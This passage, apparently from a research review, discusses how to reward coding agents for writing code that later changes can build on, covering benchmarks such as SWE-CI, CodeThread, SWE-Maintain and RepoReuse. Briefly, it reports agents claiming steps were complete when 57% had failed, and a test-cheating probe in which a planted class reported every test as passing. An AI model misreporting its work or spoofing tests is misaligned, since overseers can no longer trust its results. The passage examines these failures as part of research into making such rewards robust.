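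Another weakness of histories is that a model may have seen a public project's later versions during training and could then prepare for the supposedly unseen follow-up tasks from memory. A trainer can avoid this by inventing as many tasks as needed, but those tasks reflect the inventor's idea of what might change. A reasonable compromise would be to train on invented changes and check the results on real ones.

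### Scoring a long series of changes

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer span of development. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project and aims for a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) away. The researchers began with 4,923 projects and 8,311 possible pairs of versions, but only 137 pairs passed the technical checks.

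An agent called the Architect checks which of the later version's tests fail and writes up to five requirements in plain language. Another agent, the Programmer, implements them. The cycle repeats up to 20 times, each time starting from the code the Programmer left. Both agents normally use the same model.

After each round, the researchers count the tests that the code passes. If the original version passed s tests, the target version passes t and the current code passes p, the score for the round is

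a = (p − s) / (t − s) if p is at least s

a = (p − s) / s if p is below s

A score of 1 means the agent has reached the target, and −1 means it has broken everything that used to work. If the original passed 40 tests and the target passes 60, code that passes 50 scores 0.5, and code that passes 30 scores −0.25.

EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average. For n rounds with scores a₁ to aₙ, it is

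e = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γⁿaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

The constant γ is 1 or more. At 1, all rounds count equally. Higher values give more weight to later rounds, where code written with the future in mind is expected to score better. If one agent's scores fall from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.5 and another's rise from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7, both have an EvoScore of 0.6 with γ = 1. With γ = 2, the declining agent gets 0.56 and the improving one gets 0.64.

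Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and Claude Opus models led throughout. When γ rose, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models moved up the ranking, while MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models moved down. Most models avoided breaking any previously passing test in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

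EvoScore is useful for choosing a model to maintain a project, but it would make a poor reward for code. The same model is the author, the successor and the writer of the requests, so a high score could come from good structure or just from skill at working around bad structure. The requests also depend on the current code, so two versions of a program would get different follow-up tasks. And a score can rise simply because the agent started slowly. To score the code itself, a researcher could freeze two models' code after, say, five rounds and give both versions to the same successor with the same list of requests.

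### Choosing the successor

The successor has to be good enough to complete some of the follow-up tasks but not all of them. A current frontier model would probably make any of the suggested changes to either shipping calculator, tangled or not, so the two versions would tie. They would also tie with a very weak model, which would fail on both. A trainer can run several candidate successors on a sample of programs and pick one that completes about half the tasks.

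Using the same model as author and successor is convenient and matches how people use agents that maintain their own code. However, a model may find its own habits easier to follow than other readers would, and training could strengthen those habits. If the successor keeps learning along with the author, modification success would also rise as the successor improved, even if the code stayed the same. A trainer can avoid this by using a frozen copy as the successor. *CODESKILL* (2026) similarly rewards written advice, known as skills, based partly on how well a frozen Qwen model codes when it receives the advice.

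If the successor, the model that makes the later changes, is weaker and from another model family, the score is less likely to reward habits that only the original model's family understands. A weaker successor's success also depends more on the code it is given. But the score may then favor code simple enough for a weak reader when a stronger one would do better with a more powerful abstraction. Using two or three different successors would help with both problems but take more compute.

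For software that people will maintain, the most relevant test would have people make the later changes. But someone who has made a change to one version of the code already knows how to make it in the other. Each version therefore needs different people, and the researcher needs many of them to average out differences in skill. A model can start on each version with no memory of the other. Most current experiments use models to make the later changes. For example, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has an agent make the same follow-up change to code written by people and code written by agents.

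### Counting completion and effort

The simplest score is whether the successor completes the change, but its own report is not enough to establish that. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, agents that reported a step as complete and mentioned no problem had still failed it 57% of the time. The tests also need protection, because they run code that the author wrote. While trying to cheat their own tests, Zeng and colleagues got one step to pass by planting a class that reported every test as successful. In a follow-up experiment, an author could leave such a class in the first version, and every later change would seem to succeed. The researchers' remedy was to load their own test runner first.

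Effort can distinguish two versions of a program even when the successor completes every change to both. Raising the island supplement takes one edit in the rule-based calculator and three in the tangled one. Wang and colleagues measure effort as the share of lines that the successor changes. MaintainCoder scores far better than plain GPT-4o-mini on this measure, with 29.4% against 140% on the tasks of mixed difficulty, because its first versions were several times longer. The successor changed slightly more lines in MaintainCoder's programs, 19 on average compared with 17. Wang and colleagues defend the percentage by saying that good refactoring often adds lines, which is true, but a model trained on it could improve its score by padding the program.

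Counting the successor's steps avoids this problem, as long as giving up early doesn't count as saving effort. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CoReMem*, use a reward that ensures this:

R = W − n if the successor completes the task

R = αf if it does not

Here n is the number of steps, f is the share of the task's new tests that pass, and α sets how much partial progress counts. The constant W is larger than the maximum number of steps plus α. With a limit of 100 steps, α = 1 and W = 102, a success in 30 steps scores 72 and a success in 90 steps scores 12, while a failure never scores more than 1. Every success therefore scores higher than every failure, and the number of steps affects only the scores of successes.

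### Turning the score into a reward

Suppose the trainer from the shipping example sets ten follow-up tasks, such as adding a region or a weight band. A modest successor completes seven of them on the rule-based version and four on the tangled one, so modification success, m, is 0.7 and 0.4. A simple way to add this to the test result, r, is

reward = r(1 + 0.5m)

This formula is only an illustration. The factor of 0.5 is arbitrary, and a gap of three tasks in ten could easily be luck. The wrong version has r = 0, so it gets no reward however easy it is to change, and the trainer doesn't need to run any follow-up tasks on it.

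| Version | Test result r | Modification success m | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Tangled | 1 | 0.4 | 1.20 | +0.35 | +0.33 |
| Wrong | 0 | not run | 0 | −0.85 | −0.67 |

The update now favours the rule-based version, but it still reinforces the tangled one. In this group, raising the factor above 0.5 would slightly increase the tangled version's advantage, because its modification success of 0.4 is above the group's average, which is 0.37 if the wrong version counts as zero.

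When every attempt passes the tests, however, training slightly discourages the tangled version. In a group with only the two correct versions, the average reward is 1.275, so the tangled version has an advantage of −0.075 and the other has +0.075. With a pass-or-fail reward, both advantages would be zero. Groups in which every attempt passes become more common as models get better at passing tests, so the delayed signal has more influence.

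### Training runs so far

As of early December 2026, no known published training run rewards the author of code for the success of later changes to it. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) aims for maintainable code, but it uses an agent to inspect the attempts that pass the tests and rank them by quality, without waiting for later changes.

The general idea is older. In *Free Idea*, Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting test-driven development, suggested training models on changes instead of finished code. He had noticed that coding models add factories, registries and support for old versions to small projects that don't need them. A large, finished codebase contains many such structures, but it doesn't show when each one became worth its complexity, whereas the history of changes might. Beck therefore proposed training on projects that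 grew through small, safe steps. Another version of the idea is to generate many possible next versions of a program and keep the promising ones, so that the model learns which changes tend to turn out well. This comes close to rewarding modification success, except that Beck doesn't say how to decide which versions are promising. He calls the training ideas "complete speculation" and has never trained a large model.

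Other researchers have built parts of such a system for things other than program structure. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) gives an agent extra reward for creating a skill that is used successfully in a later task. Li and colleagues come closest to the procedure for code. In their experiments, an agent finishes one task on a project and leaves a short note for the next task. The next task runs several times from the same inherited code, sometimes with the note, sometimes without it, and once with a note from a different project. The note's value is the average reward of the runs with the right note minus the average reward of the runs with no note.

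The researchers used this comparison to train a 27-billion-parameter model. On ChainSWE, the trained model completed 25.7% of the tasks with notes, compared with 21.0% for the untrained model without them, and it took 17% fewer steps. These differences reflect both the notes and the training. The run shows that a trainer can base a reward on work that starts from inherited code, but the model learned to use notes well as a successor. Training a model to write the inherited code would require keeping the successor fixed while varying that code.

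## Whether later failures come from poor structure or from inherited bugs

In the ChainSWE and SWE-STEPS experiments, agents completed fewer follow-up tasks on their own code than on the developers' code. This may be because agents write code that is hard to change. But their earlier work may also contain bugs that cause later tasks to fail, even if the code is well organised.

When a follow-up task fails, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is poor structure or an inherited bug. Suppose the six hidden tests for the shipping calculator had left out large orders to an island. The wrong version, which charges an islander nothing for shipping a €100 order, would then have passed. Now the shop raises the island supplement from €4 to €5, and the tests for this change include a €100 island order. The successor correctly changes the 4 to a 5, but the function still returns 0 and the test fails.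 A trainer who saw only the failure might conclude that the code was hard to change, although it is as tidy as the rule-based version.

The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. One more test would catch this bug as soon as the model finished, whereas follow-up tasks take a lot of resources and are worth running mainly if they reveal something that better tests would not.

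Many later failures do involve an earlier bug. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build 73 features in stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. The agents were not told whether a stage had passed. They got the new behaviour right in 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Of the later stages that failed, 72.9% involved a defect from an earlier stage, and in about 95% of the stages after a failure the agent never noticed the error. But like Zeng and colleagues, the researchers did not have agents attempt the same stages starting from correct code. Two other experiments from 2026 make that comparison and reach different conclusions.

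### The same follow-up on human and agent code

CodeThread, the method behind *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. Take a project with a known issue, and delete the bodies of certain functions that the issue depends on. Keep their names and parameters.
2. Have an agent write the functions again from a description.
3. Keep the result only if it passes all the tests that the developers' version passed, and still fails the tests for the issue.
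4. Have the same model fix the issue twice, once on the developers' functions and once on its own.

The researchers started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Step 3 removed many of them, leaving between 186 and 233 of the 441 SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the model. The fairest comparison between models uses the 406 tasks that remained for all four models. The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, when a model worked on its own functions instead of the developers'. The last column pools the four benchmarks.

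| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | FeatBench | All 406 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 | −6.2 |

The FeatBench column covers only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain there is one task and GPT-5's loss is two. Each difference on SWE-bench Multilingual is also one task, out of 32. Together, the models succeeded in 51.2% of attempts on human code and 45.8% on their own, a gap of 5.5 points. An earlier version of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, described the drops as consistent across all four models, but in the later figures GPT-5 solved 187 tasks with human code and 187 with its own.

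Across the larger sets of tasks available for each model, there were 454 cases where the model succeeded with one version of the inherited code and failed with the other. It succeeded only with human code in 292 of them and only with its own code in 162. Each attempt ran once, so many of these differences are probably luck, but luck alone would have split them about evenly.

To find out how the two groups differed, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data. It gives each of twelve features an odds ratio, which estimates how that feature shifts the odds that the success came on the human code, with 1 meaning no shift.

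Four of the features compare the first-step code on standard maintainability metrics: cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (which penalises nested branches), the number of logical lines, and Halstead volume (a measure of size based on operators and operands). All four odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03. These estimates are very uncertain, and the interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so the metrics could still matter somewhat.

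A difference between the agent's functions and the developers' in how they check input or handle errors was a better predictor, with odds 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model applied these labels, and a human check confirmed 48 of 50. Two other features had clear effects. The odds were higher on easier tasks and when the follow-up patch added more code to the agent's version than to the human one. But the extra code was added during the follow-up itself, so it may be a symptom of trouble rather than a cause. All twelve features, the model and the benchmark together explained little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.069).

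The researchers also had a language model trace individual failures. It examined 262 cases in which only the human code led to success and the agent's functions differed from the developers' in more than style. It attributed the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%). In 74.4%, it judged the failure unrelated to the difference, and the study did not identify what caused those failures.

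In one of the paper's examples, from a TypeScript project, the agent's first version gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the developers' version did not have, and clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. When the follow-up task required a similar option, the agent gave it the same property, and all nine follow-up tests failed. This inherited bug does not count as an inherited test failure because the earlier tests did not check for it.

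### The same follow-up after an agent's own changes

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effects of badly organised code from those of inherited test failures. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 series of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes the second change twice, once on top of the developers' first change and once on top of its own. It then makes the third change twice, once after the developers' first two changes and once after its own. The agent starts each task in a fresh session, so it inherits the code but has no memory of earlier tasks.

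The researchers replayed the developers' changes in order and checked that all earlier tests kept passing, except the few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. Any failure on an earlier test must therefore come from the agent's code.

Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own history (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). When all earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. Both runs in a pair start from identical code, so the difference on the first change in each series indicates how much of the gap could be chance. On that change, the runs that went on to use the agent's history did 1.8 points better.

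Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's code passed all earlier tests before the next task began. In the last three columns, a task is a success only if the earlier tests also pass.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | New task alone, change in points | With earlier tests, developers' history | With earlier tests, agent's history | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
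| All later tasks | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Two-thirds of the inherited versions already failed an earlier test, and agents hardly ever fixed these failures. Unfixed failures also count against the next task, which accounts for part of the 21.9-point gap. But agents' success rate on the new tasks alone was also 7.6 points lower. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and did not already solve the next task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own history, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

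Only some of the inherited failures were bugs in the ordinary sense. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the requested behaviour was missing. In another 26%, the tests used names or parameters that the code did not have, which may reflect the developers' choice of names as much as any fault in the agent's work. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Even in that last group, the agents' solve rate on new tasks was 4.4 points lower when they worked from their own history.

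A bug can spread from one task to the next, as happened in python_unidiff, a library that reads patches. An agent had to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. Its code lost the line endings when it split the string into lines, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept strings. The agent found its earlier code, reused the faulty logic and failed again. When the same agent started the second task from the developers' code instead, it wrapped the string so that the library could read it like a file, as the developers had done, and passed.

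Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code which passes the earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own code. The +2.7 figure supports this, but it counts earlier tests as well as the new task. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of nearly four points is possible.

Results for individual tasks in this group were also mixed. Counting earlier tests, agents succeeded only on their own history in 53 cases and only on the developers' history in 36. The researchers tested whether six properties of the agent's earlier change could explain this. The most useful was its overlap with the functions that the developers would modify for the next task. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap went with 2.2 times the odds of succeeding where the agent had failed on the developers' history. When the agent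 succeeded on both, the same increase went with 14% fewer tokens. This is probably because the agent had already found and reshaped some of the right code in its earlier change.

Simpler code seems to have helped too. Agents more often succeeded on their own history but not on the developers' when their earlier change had lower cognitive complexity than the developers' version. This link is tentative. Four of the 24 estimates had intervals that excluded zero, and about one would be expected to by chance. Pan and colleagues give the link little weight and emphasise that no property they measured predicted when an agent's history would cause a failure. That is true, but the test was weak because there were only 36 such failures.

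### Why the two experiments disagree

The overall gap is 5.5 points in CodeThread and 5.6 in SWE-Maintain. In SWE-Maintain, the gap nearly disappears when the inherited code passes its earlier tests. CodeThread still shows a gap even though it required the first step to pass its existing tests.

One reason may be that the tests check different things. CodeThread uses each project's existing tests, which may cover only part of what a function does, so an agent that rewrites the whole function can change untested behaviour. SWE-Maintain tests the specific behaviour that each change introduced. Its changes are also small, with a median of 17 changed lines in the developers' versions, so there are fewer places for an unnoticed difference.

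This probably explains part of CodeThread's gap. Cases that succeeded only on human code outnumber those that succeeded only on agent code by 130. The 54 failures that the language model traced to a difference in behaviour amount to about two-fifths of that surplus. The true share could be lower, since differences in behaviour may also explain some of the cases that succeeded only on agent code. It could also be higher if the language model missed some failures caused by such differences.

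CodeThread and SWE-Maintain also differ in how much agent-written code the later tasks involve. CodeThread's follow-up tasks depend on functions that the agent has just written. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier changes, and 78 involve no file that the developers had changed earlier. SWE-Maintain's projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, so a successor can read most of the code. If agents do write code that is harder to work with, the effect would be easier to see in CodeThread. Its largest single drop came on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long changes to professional codebases.

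Both experiments favour easier tasks. CodeThread leaves out tasks where the agent fails the first step. In SWE-Maintain, the tasks with passing inherited code were easier even when agents built on the developers' history instead. Agents then completed 54.3% of those tasks, compared with 23.7% of the rest. Both results are therefore weak evidence about difficult tasks, where good structure might help most.

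CodeThread also limits how much the structure of the code can vary. The agent writes its functions from a description that a language model wrote from the developers' code. The example in the paper lists the steps of the original function in order and names the helper functions it calls. An agent that follows such a list will often reproduce the developers' design, which may be one reason the maintainability metrics predicted so little.

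The simplest explanation for both results is that later work often depends on behaviour that the earlier code got wrong. SWE-Maintain's tests catch many of these bugs before the next task starts, while CodeThread's tests miss more of them. Structure may account for some of CodeThread's unexplained failures. To test this, a researcher could run the human and agent versions of each function on thousands of generated inputs, keep only the pairs whose outputs always match, and repeat each follow-up task several times.

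### Clean and messy versions of the same program

Both experiments compare code by different authors, which may differ in behaviour as well as structure. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, varied the structure directly. They built six pairs of projects, each pair a cleaner and a messier version with the same behaviour. For three pairs, an agent degraded a clean project by merging functions, duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, it cleaned up a messy project. The test suite had to keep passing.

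The researchers then had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 trials in total. The average pass rate was 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to success. But on the cleaner code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

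Pass rates were above 90%, so clean code had little room to improve them. A weaker successor might have shown a difference. The hidden tests also covered only the new behaviour, so the score would not show whether the agent broke something else more often in one version.

The reduction in token use is also uncertain. In a typical set of ten identical runs, the highest input token count was about 2.5 times the lowest. The agent used fewer input tokens with the cleaner code on 16 of the 27 main tasks and more on the other 11. On six control tasks, which involved only code that was the same in both versions, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens on the cleaner side. The overall difference of 7% is not far above this noise.

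The saving came mainly from tasks that crossed module boundaries, where input tokens fell by 10.7%. For tasks centred on one very complex function or class, input tokens rose by 1.8%. Two tasks suggest why. In the Java library commons-bcel, the clean-up had replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper and used 35% fewer input tokens. In another project, genie, the clean-up had added helpers around a complicated piece of logic but left the logic unchanged. The agent had more code to look through and used 8% more input tokens.

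Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells the static analyser that defines "clean" in this study. They also chose the projects and controlled the creation of both versions and the tasks. The unchanged pass rate is more convincing because it doesn't support the company's case.

Poor structure may do more harm when a change is difficult. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked language models to clean up 5,000 short Python programs without changing their behaviour. They graded the programs with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls with problems such as deep nesting and duplication. Medium-sized models were 15 to 30% less likely to break programs that scored 9 or above than programs that scored lower. But the researchers did not vary the programs' health themselves, so difficult problems could have led to both tangled code and risky edits.

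*From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) describes a similar pattern when an agent aims for a better CodeHealth score. On code that scored about 9, this guidance raised the rate of effective refactorings by 26 to 34 percentage points over a basic prompt. On code that scored 5, it raised the rate by only 1 point in C++ and lowered it by 8 points in Java and 25 in Python. On poor code, guided agents attempted structural edits that more often broke the program.

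If poor structure makes edits more likely to break something, it can also cause the bugs that later changes inherit. A tangled first change could lead to a mistake in the second, which the third then inherits as a failing test. SWE-Maintain's split would attribute the later failure to the inherited bug. Excluding all versions with inherited failures would therefore also exclude some of the harm done by poor structure. Three changes may be too few for much of this harm to build up. A series like SlopCodeBench's, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, gives it more time.

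### People working on code written with AI help

All the successors so far have been models, but *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) used people. Developers first added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. Then 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Nearly all the participants in the experiment were professionals. The researchers passed on only solutions that met the acceptance tests, so the second group inherited no known failures.

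The median time for the second task was 136 minutes on code written with AI help and 173 minutes on code written without it. Times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and the interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on the AI-assisted code. After the second task, average CodeHealth was 8.49 for the AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the rest, and median test coverage was 70% in both groups.

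These results are consistent with SWE-Maintain's finding that code that passes its tests is about equally easy to extend no matter who wrote it. But the trial could have missed a medium-sized effect. The researchers planned for at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting one. Nearly half of the trial's participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the completion times are their own estimates.

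The experiment took place in late 2024 and early 2025. The developers who used AI in the first phase mostly relied on assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and the researchers saw none of them hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The result may therefore not apply to code that an agent writes alone.

A more basic limit is that the two kinds of solution had similar CodeHealth. If their structure was much the same, the second group would have worked equally fast on both whether or not structure matters. The trial provides evidence about AI assistance but little about how much good structure helps. Markus Borg, the first author of both the trial and the study of 5,000 Python programs, works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric.

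### What a modification reward would pay for

A reward for successful follow-up tasks would probably depend mostly on correct behaviour, unless the trainer first removed the effect of correctness. Suppose the trainer uses the formula from the shipping example, r(1 + 0.5m), and the original tests again leave out large island orders, so all three versions pass. As before, the successor completes seven of the ten follow-up tasks on the rule-based version and four on the tangled one. On the wrong version, it makes the same seven changes correctly, but three of them fail because their tests include a large island order.

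| Version | Test result r | Modification success m | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | +0.10 |
| Tangled | 1 | 0.4 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.4 | 1.20 | −0.05 |

The right version gets the highest reward, but tidy code with a bug gets the same reward as correct code that is hard to follow. The model would learn to avoid both faults without being told which one it had made. If bugs are much more common than badly tangled code, as they seem to be in SWE-Maintain, it would mostly learn to write fewer bugs. That is useful, but it could learn this sooner and more efficiently from more thorough tests.

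The follow-up tasks can supply some of those tests, because the trainer can run their checks of old behaviour on the frozen code before any successor starts work. In the example, checking large island orders before the price change would expose the wrong version immediately. Its r would become 0, and m would then measure structure in the remaining versions. A trainer should still score new behaviour separately from old behaviour that the successor broke, because tangled code can cause either kind of failure.

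The remaining signal may be small. With a capable successor, the clean and messy projects differed in effort but not in success. If one version allowed 50% of follow-up tasks to succeed and another 45%, a trainer would need about 800 attempts on each for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A reward based on ten follow-up tasks will therefore often favour the worse of two similar versions. However, two attempts at the same task may differ more than this, as the calculators do, and training can average over many noisy comparisons.

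Follow-up tasks are most useful for finding faults that no reasonable test of the first task would catch. SWE-Maintain includes such a case in parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules. An agent had to make one of the library's classes work with Python 3, which lacks some Python 2 names, such as `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, new code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the module, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests.

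The comparison is not quite fair, because the new code also used `_number_types`, a name the developers invented and the agent could not have predicted. But the missing `xrange` is still a weakness in the agent's solution, because the agent fixed only the lines it was working on and left the rest of the module unprepared for Python 3.

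## How to reward abstractions that later tasks reuse

The developers of parse_crontab defined `xrange` once for the whole module, so later code could use it unchanged. To detect this kind of reuse, a trainer can run static analysis after a successor finishes a follow-up task and list the functions from the earlier task that the new code calls. The author's reward can then include a bonus for those functions.

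Reuse could be a sign of understanding because Naur's account depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already handles. An author whose function also serves an unforeseen task has probably separated what the two situations share from what was particular to the first. Suppose an attempt at the shipping calculator gives the weight rule a function of its own:

```python
def base_price(weight):
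    return 9 if weight > 2 else 5
```

The shop later starts charging for returns. The charge depends on weight in the same way, but has no island supplement or exemption for large orders. A successor can call `base_price`. In the tangled version, the weight rule exists only as differences between totals, so the successor would have to write it again, and every later price change would have to be made in both places.

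A reuse bonus credits specific pieces of code, whereas modification success gives one score to the whole program. But reuse depends on the successor as well as the author. If the successor never looks for `base_price`, or writes its own version instead, a good function will seem useless.

### How often agents reuse code

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reuse existing code. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five tasks, set in established Python libraries. The agent starts each task in a new session, on code that includes its own earlier work. For each task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a reference solution that calls functions from the original library and from earlier tasks. The reuse rate is the share of those functions that the agent's code also calls. Each function counts once, however often the agent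 calls it, and a local copy under the same name doesn't count.

The researchers tested four models, each with two sets of tools for reading and editing files. In every combination, the agents read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written. But the share they called fell from 83.9% to 69.1% over the chain, even though the task descriptions listed these functions and encouraged reuse. Giving the agents the full source code of their earlier work made hardly any difference.

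The share of chains containing a function that the agent had rewritten instead of calling rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. This measure is cumulative, so it could not fall. Pass rates barely moved, so a reward based on tests would not have discouraged the duplicates.

The reuse rate is a little unfair to agents, because a good solution may not need the functions that the reference solution calls. The duplicate count is harder to dismiss, because a rewritten function counts as a duplicate only if it calls at least 80% of the functions that the original called.

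Human reviewers may not discourage duplication either. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that pull requests by AI agents contained more redundant code (code that does the same job as other code but is written differently) than those by people. Reviewers still responded less negatively to the agents' pull requests.

### Compression as a measure of generality

Researchers were measuring the generality of a library long before coding agents existed. A good library shortens the programs written with it, so they compared the total length with and without it:

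total = length of the library + combined length of the programs that use it

Suppose a calculation takes 30 tokens and a call to a function that performs it takes 5. If the calculation is used once, writing the function raises the total from 30 tokens to 35. If it is used twice, the function cuts the total from 60 to 40, and if it is used five times, from 150 to 55. The measure therefore favours functions that several programs need and penalises those that only one needs.

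*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) learned its library this way. It alternated between searching for programs that solve a set of tasks and looking through its solutions for parts worth keeping. Before looking for those parts, it rewrote the solutions in many equivalent forms to expose similarities hidden in the original text. For example, it extracted `map`, which applies any operation to every element of a list, from one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number.

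DreamCoder built new library functions from earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and then sorted lists by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program needed 5 function calls with the library and 32 without it. On 108 text-editing problems it had not trained on, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Part of this gain came from a neural network that learned to guide the search. But DreamCoder also did better than versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them, which suggests that compression produced more general functions.

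DreamCoder's programs were short expressions in a small functional language. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program may be unreadable, as in Perl golf, a game in which players compete to write the shortest Perl program for a task. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, therefore measured length by how well a language model could predict the code:

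total = −log p(library) − sum of log p(program, given the library)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the text. Each predictable token adds little to the total, so conventional code can score better than shorter, cryptic code. The researchers rejected any rewrite that made a program pass fewer tests than before.

The Librarian method samples several rewrites of related programs and keeps the one with the lowest total. On collections of 30 competition programs, it cut the total by 47% on average and raised the share of tests passed by about 6 points. Each library function served about five programs on average, although 38% served only one.

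Two smaller experiments suggest that this kind of compression tracks useful structure. In one, four of the researchers compared only 19 pairs of rewrites without knowing the scores, and their preferences agreed with this measure more often than with token counts or cyclomatic complexity. In the other, GPT-3.5 used the libraries to solve problems that hadn't been used to build them. It solved 69.9% of a set of drawing problems, compared with 49.3% using libraries from an earlier method. These problems were very simple, and Kovačič and colleagues warn that compression may not correlate with reuse in large projects.

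Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents to refactor whole repositories. In the twelve collections with published results, the rewrites were 1.2 to 9.1 times as long as the originals by the same measure. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same code again instead of calling it. The models date from 2025, but the duplicates in RepoReuse look like a milder form of the same behavior. Kovačič and colleagues suspect that some agents had been trained on correctness alone, and they suggest rewarding compression instead.

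Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, did train models on a compression reward, though for sequences of actions and not for code. Their method, ReuseRL, collects successful attempts and builds a dictionary of action sequences that recur in them, such as searching for an object and then picking it up. A successful attempt earns

reward = 1 − λs / T

where s is the smallest number of dictionary entries that can spell out the attempt, T is the maximum number of steps, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Eight steps made of two familiar four-step routines have s = 2, while eight steps with no familiar routine have s = 8. Failed attempts earn 0, so a compact failure gains nothing.

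The researchers compared ReuseRL with GRPO and with a penalty on the number of steps:

| Training | Household tasks in unfamiliar settings | Cooking game | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.9% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| GRPO with length penalty | 91.8% | 64.0% | 77.0% |
| ReuseRL | 93.3% | 81.7% | 80.4% |

On the household tasks, nearly all the gain came from brevity, since ReuseRL beat the length penalty by only two scenes out of 134. The two methods differed in the cooking game, where the agent trained with the length penalty learned to follow the cookbook literally and burned already-cooked ingredients by cooking them again. The agent trained with ReuseRL mostly avoided this mistake.

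Rewarding reuse also carried a risk in the same game. When the dictionary drew on a long record of past successes, routines from easy recipes dominated it, and the agent solved 9.0% of the hard recipes, compared with 18.5% without that record. A reward for familiar patterns can suppress the rare ones that difficult tasks need. The models were also small, with under 2 billion parameters, and the researchers had to define the action types by hand for each game.

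### A bonus for skills used in the next task

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* rewards code reuse more directly. Its method, SAGE, trains an agent on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as a phone, a music service and the payment app Venmo. The agent completes tasks by writing Python code that operates the apps. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each containing three tasks with similar instructions.

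One round of training works like this:

1. Pick two tasks from the same scenario, and give the agent an empty skill library.
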